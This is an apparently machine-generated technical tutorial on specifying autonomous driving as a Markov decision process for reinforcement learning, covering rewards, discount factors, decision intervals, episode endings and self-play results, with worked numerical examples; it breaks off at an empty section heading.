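# Specifying driving as a Markov decision process for reinforcement learning: states, discrete actions and rewards for collision avoidance

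## What a Markov decision process is and how a drive becomes one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Nobody tells the program which action would have been right. Learning to drive this way takes far more practice than anyone could safely gather on public roads, so researchers train in simulation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one network on the equivalent of 630 years of driving on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

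Before training can start, the designer has to state the driving task in a form that a learning algorithm can use. This is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions that reinforcement learning adopted from optimal control. An MDP specifies the situations that can arise (states), what the vehicle can do in them (actions), what follows each action, and how good the result is (rewards). The designer has to express everything they want from the trained driver through these four parts.

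### The parts of the process

An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later. $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step, a single number. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about a third. In a driving task, the program learns to choose the actions of one vehicle, called the ego vehicle. The decision interval is the simulated time between one choice of action and the next, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

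The transition probabilities cover everything the ego vehicle does not decide, such as grip, brake response and what other drivers do. Researchers use a simulator instead of writing these probabilities out for a road. It takes a state and an action and produces the next state. The simulator's dynamics are still part of the specification, and mistakes in them affect the driving. Sisask and colleagues found early on that their simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage. They added a friction limit, with a coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, so that a car entering a bend too fast runs wide. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without those factors, their policies made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics.

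A state is "Markov" if, given that state and the present action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process, which is also the practical way for a designer to read it. A list of car positions doesn't meet this condition, because two cars at the same spot may have different speeds, and an earlier position would help to tell them apart. Adding the speeds to the state fixes that particular problem.

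A real vehicle rarely observes the complete state. Its observation may leave out a cyclist behind a van or the friction of the road. A partially observable MDP keeps state and observation separate. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adds to the MDP tuple a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the last action and the state it led to.

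A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the quantity that the policy should make as large as possible on average, the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+1+k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps of delay, so the first reward keeps its full weight and the second keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of its weight.

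The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses every action. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the vehicle first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The highest values that any policy can achieve, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

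The value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over all actions $a$. A vehicle with $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action at each step, without looking ahead.

### A crossing worked through

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 30 m from the point where its path crosses another car's. The other car will reach that point in 3 s. Every 0.5 s the ego vehicle picks an acceleration of −4, 0 or +2 m/s² and holds it until the next choice. The rewards are −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arrival. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) used the same three reward values to train a simulated car to cross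 junctions without traffic lights.

Both paths are fixed, so steering plays no part, and the ego vehicle is a point that cannot reverse. The other car never reacts to it. With a margin included, the other car blocks the crossing point from 1 s before it gets there until 1 s after, which is from 2 s to 4 s into the episode. The ego vehicle collides if it reaches the point within that window and otherwise counts as having arrived. Either event ends the episode, and the final step still carries the 0.01 penalty. The discount factor is 1. The state consists of the ego vehicle's distance to the crossing point, its speed, and the time until the other car gets there, starting at (30, 10, 3). This state is Markov because these three numbers and the chosen acceleration determine what happens next.

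If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it reaches the point after exactly 3 s and collides. The return over these six steps is 6 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.06. If it brakes for two steps, it covers 4.5 m and then 3.5 m, slowing to 6 m/s. At that speed, the remaining 22 m takes another 3.67 s. It arrives 4.67 s after the start, during the tenth step, and the return is 10 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.90.

| Plan | Reaches the point after | Steps | Outcome | Return |
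|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate throughout | 2.42 s | 5 | collision | −10.05 |
| Hold speed | 3.00 s | 6 | collision | −10.06 |
| Brake one step, then hold | 3.69 s | 8 | collision | −10.08 |
| Brake two steps, then hold | 4.67 s | 10 | arrival | 0.90 |
| Hold three steps, brake four, accelerate two | 4.50 s | 9 | arrival | 0.91 |

Braking for a single step is slightly worse than not braking, because it delays the crash and so incurs the step penalty two more times. The best return is 0.91, because the window stays shut until the end of the eighth step. One way to get it is to continue at full speed to within 15 m of the crossing, brake hard for two seconds down to 2 m/s, and speed up again. Because the reward function has no term for comfort, this plan scores higher than the 0.90 plan, which most passengers would prefer.

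The ranking of plans also depends on the geometry. If the other car blocked the point for only half a second before and after reaching it, the best plan would be to accelerate throughout. The ego vehicle would then cross 0.58 s ahead of the other car, in five steps, for a return of 0.95.

The Bellman equation can be illustrated with the state (15, 10, 1.5), which the vehicle reaches by holding speed for three steps. Braking can still avoid the collision and is worth 0.94, the total reward from six more steps and arrival. Holding speed and accelerating are each worth −10.03, because either leaves the vehicle at most 10 m from the point, where even full braking cannot keep it from arriving inside the blocked window. $V^*$ at 15 m is the largest of these values, 0.94, so holding speed one step earlier, at (20, 10, 2), is worth −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93.

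Those values came from knowing exactly how both cars move. In driving tasks the transition function is often unclear, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, point out, and most work relies on methods that do without it. Q-learning is the classic one. It starts from arbitrary estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one of them after every step:

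$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Say the estimates at (15, 10, 1.5) currently stand at 0.50 for braking and −8 for each of the other actions, while the estimate for holding speed at (20, 10, 2) is −2. The vehicle holds speed, pays 0.01 and lands in (15, 10, 1.5). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new estimate is

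$$-2 + 0.5 \times [\,-0.01 + 0.50 - (-2)\,] = -0.755,$$

which is closer to the true 0.93. Only the best of the three values at 15 m enters the sum, so the update comes out the same even if the vehicle, trying things out, goes on to accelerate into the other car. When a step ends the episode, no next state exists and the target is the reward alone, −10.01 for a step that ends in a collision.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020), these estimates converge on the optimal values if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often and stores the values discretely, as in a table. A real road scene has far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to replace it.

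### Two ways of using a finite list of actions

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 studies that used CARLA. More than 80% of them used methods that learn without a model of the transitions. Deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization are two standard choices, and they use the list of actions differently.

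A deep Q-network takes the observation as input and has one output per action. For the crossing it would have three outputs, estimating the return from −4, 0 and +2 m/s², and the vehicle would take the action with the largest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on video games with between 4 and 18 valid actions. It uses one output per action because a single pass through the network then gives all the values, whereas a network that takes the action as an input needs a pass for each action. Training moves the output for the chosen action towards the Q-learning target. Successive steps of an episode are too similar to make good training data, so the program stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. It computes the targets with older, frozen weights, and it occasionally takes a random action to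 explore. A short list of actions is useful because the target includes a maximum over them. The program can easily find the largest of three values, but with a continuous range of accelerations it would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains the policy directly. The network gives each action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The program then draws an action at those odds. Alongside the policy it trains a critic, an estimate of $V(s)$. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected; training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a brake on the size of each change. With $\rho$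 for the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)\right].$$

Suppose that at 15 m the policy brakes with probability 0.30, the critic's predicted return is −4, and braking leads to a return of 0.94. The advantage is 4.94. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops growing once the probability of braking reaches 0.36, however large the advantage, and raising it further requires new experience. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

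PPO can also handle continuous actions, for example by having the network output the centre of a bell curve over accelerations. Sisask and colleagues instead use it with a fixed grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. They train the policy with a form of self-play, in which copies of it drive many of the vehicles at once.

### What the designer has to settle

Neither algorithm contains anything about roads. Mnih and colleagues and Schulman and colleagues both tested theirs on Atari games. The task and the learner can even be separate pieces of software, as in the driving simulator and training system described in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). A C program computes the vehicles' motion, the observations and the rewards. The learning runs separately on the graphics processor, and the network is resized automatically to fit whichever observations the designer has switched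 on.

A specification that such a learner can use has to state:

- how vehicles move, how other road users behave and how an episode starts;
- what the ego vehicle observes, and in what encoding;
- which actions it can choose from;
- the decision interval;
- what ends an episode, and whether that ending belongs to the task (termination) or is a cut-off for convenience, such as a time limit (truncation);
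- which events earn reward or a penalty, and how much;
- the discount factor.

Theory gives limited guidance on these choices. Sutton and Barto use driving as an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, asking whether there is a right level at which to define the actions: pedal and steering wheel movements, tyre torques, the driver's muscle twitches or choices of where to go. They call such choices of representation "more art than science".

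A learning algorithm cannot make these choices itself, because it compares policies by their return, which is undefined until designers set the rewards, the discount factor and when an episode ends. A program that could edit its own reward function could also maximize its return by doing so, without driving. Designers can still automate part of the work with a search, training on several action lists or penalty sizes and keeping whichever gives the fewest crashes, but they have to choose crashes as the measure.

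These decisions can greatly affect how well the car drives. In their junction experiments, Isele and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with the same rewards but two different action lists. One list let the car accelerate, brake or hold its speed throughout the crossing, and the other only let it wait or go. On a six-lane road in heavy traffic, the wait-or-go car got across in 98.46% of 10,000 trials. The car that could control its speed throughout got across in 82.97%, even though it had four times as many training runs. The two networks also used different grids to represent the junction, so the action list may not explain the whole gap.

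Rewards can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Sisask and colleagues represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any vehicle that touched it. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA. In about 16% of them, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line, which would have incurred no red-light penalty in training. A gap like this does not always lead to violations. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, ran very few red lights, although its traffic-light reward was very similar as far as Sisask and colleagues knew.

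## Choosing the decision interval, the discount factor and when an episode ends

In the crossing example, the car chose an acceleration every 0.5 s, the discount factor was 1, and the episode ended at a collision or on arrival. These settings depend on each other. The discount factor applies once per step, so how much it reduces a reward several seconds away depends on the length of a step. Ending an episode removes all later rewards, and the discount factor determines how much those rewards would have been worth.

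### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is what $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps would give without discounting. Multiplying this number of steps by the decision interval $\Delta t$ gives the effective horizon in seconds:

$$H = \frac{\Delta t}{1-\gamma}$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ gives a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, a reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight. The common choice $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 100 decisions, which is 10 s if the vehicle decides every 0.1 s and 200 s if it decides every 2 s.

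Published driving tasks cover this whole range. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) collected the settings of ten of them. Only one of the ten papers stated its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length in full, so Knox and colleagues had to request missing details for the other nine. The table compares four of these tasks with two newer ones. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a policy for staying close to recorded human drives. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained vehicles to reach a destination in recorded traffic scenes.

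| Task | Decision interval | γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a crash 5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, town driving (2018) | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s | 0.5% |
| Racing game (2018) | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s | 22% |
| Canevaro and colleagues | 1 s | 0.7 | 3.3 s | 17% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s | 61% |
| Town driving by Jianyu Chen and colleagues (2019) | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s | 88% |
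| Highway lane changing | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s | 98% |

CIRL, the only paper with a complete description, has the shortest horizon. Its discount factor is 0.9 and each step lasts 0.1 s, so a crash 2 s ahead is 20 steps away and keeps $0.9^{20}$ = 12% of its weight. The penalty of −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian then counts as about −12. Knox and colleagues list the speed reward as the speed in km/h at every step, so a car travelling at 30 km/h earns 30 in a single step.

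A car braking hard at 8 m/s² takes 2.1 s and 17 m to stop from 60 km/h. At constant speed it would cover those 17 m in about 1 s, so at the last moment when full braking still works, discounting has reduced the crash penalty to about a third of its weight. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² has to begin 46 m away, 2.8 s before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle. The penalty's weight is then 5%, so the learner gets very little signal in favour of braking early.

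A designer who changes the interval can keep the weights per second the same with

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\,\Delta t'/\Delta t}.$$

A discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s step is equivalent to 0.951 per 0.5 s step and 0.818 per 2 s step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) uses a simpler rule, $\gamma = 1 - \Delta t / H$, where $\Delta t$ is the decision interval and $H$ is a horizon fixed in advance. For a 10 s horizon and 2 s steps, it gives 0.80, close to the 0.818 above. The rule fails when the interval approaches the horizon, because $\gamma$ then approaches zero.

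Rewards that arrive at every step also need converting. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) multiplies them by the length of the step, treating them as rates per second. One-off rewards, such as a collision penalty, stay the same. If a designer goes from 0.1 s to 0.5 s and leaves a time penalty at −0.01 per step, the penalty for a second of delay falls to a fifth of its previous size relative to the collision penalty.

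The conversion preserves the task but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it well. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, trained PPO on a simulated reaching task at intervals from 4 to 64 ms. Standard settings gave almost no return at 4 ms. Keeping $\gamma$ fixed hurt performance at the longer intervals, while converting it hurt performance at the shorter ones, possibly because more samples enter each gradient estimate and make it noisier. They recommend converting $\gamma$ only when the interval gets longer, and sizing the training batches so that each covers the same amount of time.

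For driving, the first half of that advice can make the horizon too short. Shortening the interval from 0.5 s to 0.1 s with $\gamma$ left at 0.951 cuts the horizon from 10 s to 2 s, but a gentle stop from 60 km/h takes 5.6 s. A designer who needs the shorter interval would do better to convert $\gamma$ to match it and reduce the noise, for instance with larger batches.

Knox and colleagues score a drive by the plain sum of its rewards, as is usual for tasks that end, and treat discounting as an aid to learning. But discounting also changes the behavior the vehicle learns. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.1 s steps, arriving one second sooner raises the value of the arrival reward by about 10%, which encourages hurrying even without a time penalty. *MILER* (2026) sets $\gamma = 1$ because an agent with unlimited time to collect its rewards gains nothing from hasty driving. This made training harder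 and required longer sequences of rewards.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) ranks the discount factor among the most important settings and recommends tuning it for each task, starting from 0.99. Canevaro and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and scored 85.1, 86.5 and 84.5 on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities. A discount factor of 0.7 gives a horizon of only 3.3 s, which was long enough because their reward compares the vehicle with a human driver at every step, so a mistake shows up almost at once. The same value would work badly for a task that only rewards arrival, since a reward 9 s away would keep only 4% of its weight.

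### How often to decide

If the decision interval is long, the vehicle cannot react in time. With an interval of 2 s, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 28 m before the agent can change its action.

Short decision intervals make learning harder. A 10 s horizon contains 10 decisions at 1 s intervals and 100 at 0.1 s, so it becomes harder to work out which of them led to a crash. The actions also become harder to tell apart. Braking at 4 m/s² for 0.1 s reduces speed by only 0.4 m/s, which the next decision can reverse. Farrahi and Mahmood recount Leemon Baird's 1994 result that, as the interval shrinks, the values of different actions in the same state converge, so small errors in the estimates can change their order.

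A short decision interval also limits exploration, because random choices tend to cancel out. Suppose a vehicle picks +2 or −2 m/s² at random. After 4 s, its speed has typically changed by 4 m/s if it chose every second, but by only 1.3 m/s if it chose every 0.1 s, so with the shorter interval it mostly explores speeds close to its starting speed.

Action repeat, or frame skip, is the usual compromise. The simulator keeps its small time step, but the policy chooses an action only every k steps. The vehicle holds that action in between while the program adds up the rewards. In the town driving task by Chen and colleagues, each action lasted four steps of 0.1 s. Farrahi and Mahmood use action repeat instead of lengthening the simulator's time step, because a longer time step can make the same actions produce different motion. If a collision happens during a held action, the program has to end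 the episode immediately.

Canevaro and colleagues held each action for ten steps of 0.1 s during training, then let the trained policy choose a new action at every step. In tests where the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle, the policy trained with one decision per second scored 86.5, compared with 77.6 for one decision every 2 s and 82.3 for one every 0.5 s. They credit the held actions with spreading out the situations in each training batch and with reducing a 15 s scene to 15 decisions. However, if $\gamma$ stayed at 0.7 throughout, the effective horizon ranged from 6.7 s with the longest interval to 1.7 s with the shortest, so the comparison may mix the effect of the decision interval with that of the horizon.

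### Collisions between two checks

Most simulators look for overlapping vehicles at separate moments. If two vehicles move far enough between checks, they can pass through each other without any recorded contact. *Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (2026), which simulates the debris of spacecraft, uses the standard name for this, tunnelling. It can happen when

$$v_{\text{rel}}\,\Delta t_{\text{check}} > d,$$

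where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed and $d$ is the distance the vehicles travel relative to each other while they overlap.

*Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) works this out for small cars, 3.13 m long and 1.46 m wide. In a head-on collision, $d$ is two car lengths, or 6.26 m. When one car drives into the side of another, $d$ is a length plus a width, or 4.59 m. With a check every 20 ms, the cars would need relative speeds of 313 and 229 m/s, respectively, to pass through each other between checks, so the risk of missing a collision is negligible.

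With longer intervals between checks, the simulator can miss collisions at lower speeds. With checks every 0.1 s, the closing speeds above which it can miss one fall to 225 and 165 km/h. Two cars that meet head-on at 120 km/h each close at 240 km/h, which exceeds the first limit. With checks every 0.5 s, the limits are 45 and 33 km/h. Two cars that meet head-on at 50 km/h each then close by 13.9 m between checks, and the simulator catches only about 45% of their collisions. Glancing hits are easier to miss because the corners overlap for a shorter time.

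A missed collision does more harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary simulation. The chance of detecting a collision falls as speed rises, so the average penalty for driving through another car falls too. Because training favours behaviour that raises the return, the policy could learn to cross the other car's path faster.

To avoid missing collisions between checks, *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests checking more often, which takes more computation, or adding a margin around each vehicle, which produces false alarms. In training, those false alarms would also teach the policy to keep a larger gap than it needs. The re-entry study instead extrapolates the relative motion in a straight line and searches for the moment of impact. It limits the time step to the time the fastest object takes to travel the length of the smallest. For a car at 50 km/h and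 a pedestrian half a metre deep, that limit would be 36 ms.

*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) shows that vehicles following each other in a platoon cannot have crashed between checks if every gap exceeds $\alpha$ at every check and no gap can change by more than $\alpha$ from one check to the next. If the closing speed is at most 30 m/s and the checks are 0.1 s apart, $\alpha$ is 3 m. In practice, action repeat is often enough. The policy can decide every half second while the simulator checks for contact every few hundredths of a second.

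### Time limits and other endings

The learner has to handle a termination, such as a collision or an arrival, differently from a truncation, such as most time limits. The reason is bootstrapping, the use of its own value estimate for the next state in place of rewards it has not yet seen. The Q-learning target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a termination} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation.} \end{cases}$$

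Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what goes wrong when software records a time limit as a termination. For example, if a car cruising on an empty motorway receives a reward of 0.1 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$, its true value is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If one step in a hundred reaches the time limit and the learner counts no reward after it, the estimate settles where $V = 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V$, at about 5.0. If the reward is −0.1 per step instead, the same mistake makes endless delay look half as bad as it is.

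When the time limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state. Pardo and colleagues show this with a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

When the car has one place left to advance and one step left, staying in the queue succeeds half the time and overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, so overtaking is better. With two steps left, the car can wait once and overtake only if the queue has not moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking immediately, and again if the first attempt changes nothing, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. So the best action in the same position depends on the time remaining.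 A policy that cannot observe the remaining time has to use one fixed mixture of the two actions. In their experiments, PPO without this input learned various poor mixtures depending on the random seed, while PPO with it learned to adapt its actions to the time remaining.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends bootstrapping at the cut-off when the time limit is only a convenience. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

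A training program must also handle batches that stop in the middle of a drive. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of routines for graphics processors, uses a next value of zero for a termination and a value supplied by the training program for a truncation, and it does not count the edge of a batch as an ending. After an ending, the next entry in memory belongs to a new drive, so its value must not enter the target. In methods that reuse old experience, a value computed when the drive stopped also goes out of date as the network improves. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of walking robots, therefore stores the true final observation and recomputes its value during training.

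It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly on two walking tasks where episodes often reach the limit. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* finds no effect with 1,000-step limits and advises against handling time limits specially when they are that long.

A bound in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) helps to judge which finding applies to a driving task. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, cutting an episode off $n$ steps after a state removes at most $r_{\max}\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ from that state's return, which is a fraction $\gamma^n$ of the largest possible return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 500 steps before the limit loses at most 0.7%, so in a 1,000-step episode the loss can exceed 0.7% only in the second half. In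 a 9 s traffic scene with 91 steps, even the first state can lose up to 40%, so advice for long episodes is unreliable for short scenes.

### When ending the episode pays

Ending an episode acts as an additional reward or penalty because it removes all future rewards and penalties. In CIRL, a car driving at a steady 30 km/h could expect a further 30 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 270 from its speed reward. A crash that ended the episode therefore lowered the expected return by 370, although the collision penalty in the reward function was only 100.

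Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call the lost part the hidden collision penalty. They trained model cars, a tenth of full size, to drive fast on closed tracks. After a crash a fixed controller backed the car away from the wall, and driving resumed after 38 steps on average in one of their simulations. They compared three ways of valuing a crash:

- The terminal version assumes that nothing follows.
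- The time-out version counts the whole recovery as a single step, which makes it practically free.
- Their own version multiplies the value after recovery by $\gamma$ once for every step that passed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 38 steps, 68% of the value remains.

On that simulated track, the three versions had average returns of 52.9, 11.1 and 139.7, and 70%, 100% and 3% of their test runs ended in a collision. The third version also subtracts the average reward to stabilise learning, and without this step its average return was 47.4. With a different learning algorithm, subtracting the average reward helped on two tracks and hurt on the third. Ending the episode at a collision is a reasonable model for a road car, because a real crash does more than delay the car by two seconds. When choosing the collision penalty, the designer still has to account for the future rewards lost by ending the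 episode.

The loss of later rewards when an episode ends may explain why Canevaro and colleagues saw only small differences when they changed the penalty for a bad ending. Penalties of −0.5, −1 and −2 scored 85.6, 86.5 and 84.4. Their reward reaches its maximum of 1 per step only when the vehicle matches the human driver exactly, so at $\gamma = 0.7$ ending an episode also loses up to 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 2.3 in later rewards. For a vehicle close to that maximum, quadrupling the written penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the total loss from about 2.8 to 4.3, or by about half. Removing terminations had a larger effect, with the score falling to 79.1 without termination for collisions and to 78.7 without termination for leaving the road.

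Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it does change how attractive it is to end an episode in a task that can end. If a vehicle receives an average reward of $p$ per step, it loses $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted future reward when the episode ends, even if it ends by arriving. At $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss is 9.9, so a vehicle with an arrival reward of 1 does better by never arriving.

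Negative rewards per step have the opposite effect and can make even a crash worthwhile. Let waiting cost $c$ per step and a crash cost $C$. If the vehicle waits $n$ steps and the rest of the drive is then worth $V$, crashing at once gives the higher return when

$$C < c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n V.$$

Without discounting, this becomes $C < cn - V$. For the rewards that Isele and colleagues used at junctions ($c = 0.01$, $C = 10$, arrival worth 1), the wait would have to exceed 1,100 steps. Knox and colleagues give the step length as 0.2 s, so the wait would have to exceed 220 s, but the episodes stopped at 20 or 60 s. Discounting limits the total cost of waiting to $c/(1-\gamma)$. If $V$ is not negative, a collision penalty above this limit makes crashing the worse option however long the wait.

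The town driving task by Chen and colleagues fails this test. Its reward function subtracted 0.1 for every 0.1 s and 10 for a collision. Each decision lasted 0.4 s, so the total discounted penalty for waiting could be up to 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. For a car with no prospect of moving again, crashing becomes the better choice once the wait reaches 29 decisions, or 11.6 s, and episodes could last 50 s. But the car also received up to 5 per 0.1 s for moving, so about one second of driving after a 40 s wait is enough to make waiting the better choice again. The problem is limited to cars that are stuck until the cut-off, and to early training, when the value estimates may not yet include the reward for driving after the wait.

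### Self-play in recorded traffic

Cornelisse and colleagues let vehicles continue after a collision, which makes their work a good case for comparing the alternatives. They used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in parallel on a graphics processor. Each scene lasts 9 s, or 91 steps of 0.1 s. One policy controls up to 64 vehicles, choosing one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles for each vehicle based on that vehicle's own observation. A vehicle's destination is the recorded vehicle's final position. The simulator counts a vehicle as having arrived when it comes within 2 m of its destination, then removes it.

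The rewards are +1 for arrival, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for touching the edge of the road. A vehicle can receive several penalties in one episode. One that collides once and still arrives receives a total of +0.25 before discounting, which is more than a vehicle that never moves receives.

The policy was trained with PPO on 10,000 scenes and tested on 10,000 others. On average, 99.81% of the vehicles in a test scene arrived, 0.44% collided, 0.31% left the road and 0.14% did none of these. Results on the training scenes were almost identical. Training took about a day on one GPU. The best imitation models of the time, which learn to reproduce recorded driving, had collisions in 5–6% of scenes.

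These averages overstate the policy's performance, because many vehicles start beside their destination and only have to stay put. Among vehicles that had to drive more than 2 m, 99.40% arrived, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. At least one vehicle failed in about 9% of test scenes, and Cornelisse and colleagues estimate roughly one crash every 30 minutes of driving.

If a collision doesn't end the episode, a vehicle can collide and still count as a success. In these results, 0.19% of vehicles failed to arrive and 0.14% neither arrived nor had an accident, so at most 0.05% had an accident and did not arrive. Nearly all of the 0.44% that collided therefore reached their destination afterwards and counted as successes. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026), which also uses GPUDrive with episodes that continue after a collision, adds a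 stricter measure that counts an arrival only if the vehicle neither collided nor left the road.

Many of the worst scenes involved roundabouts, tight corners or crowded junctions, and others involved the 91-step time limit. Cornelisse and colleagues found more collisions and more vehicles off the road in scenes with distant destinations, where vehicles tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time. The observation contains the vehicle's speed and size, the direction of its destination and the surrounding traffic, but not the remaining time. As in the queue example, a vehicle with one second left can therefore receive the same observation as one with eight seconds left.

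The policy also performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks. In 13 scenes altered to put the destinations behind the vehicles, only 53.5% of the vehicles reached them. After 15 more minutes of training on those scenes, all of them did.

In an appendix, Cornelisse and colleagues compare three ways of handling a collision in GPUDrive. They chose to ignore it, which lets the vehicle drive on with its penalty and shows the learner a wide range of situations, but vehicles may freeze. An untrained policy drives at random and hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches the destination. If 60% of such drives bring one penalty of −0.75 and 5% bring the arrival reward of 1, the average return is −0.75 × 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.40, while standing still gives 0. Training then makes acceleration less likely until the vehicles stop moving, and they never learn that driving well would earn a higher return.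 The remedy is to give the policy a bonus for keeping its choices random, large enough that vehicles reach their destinations often enough early in training. *MILER* addresses the same problem by starting with milder penalties and raising them over the first 2% of training.

Removing the vehicle at a collision, without a penalty, avoids the freezing. A crash then only forfeits the arrival reward, so a random drive earns 0 or, occasionally, 1, and moving never looks worse than standing still. But early in training most vehicles disappear within ten steps, so the simulator spends much of its time on restarts, and training may rarely cover the later parts of a scene. The policy may also behave unrealistically in a simulation that doesn't remove vehicles.

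The third option is to stop the vehicle where it crashed. This comes closest to a real collision, but the other vehicles have to learn to drive around the wrecks.

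## Choosing what the vehicle observes and how to encode it

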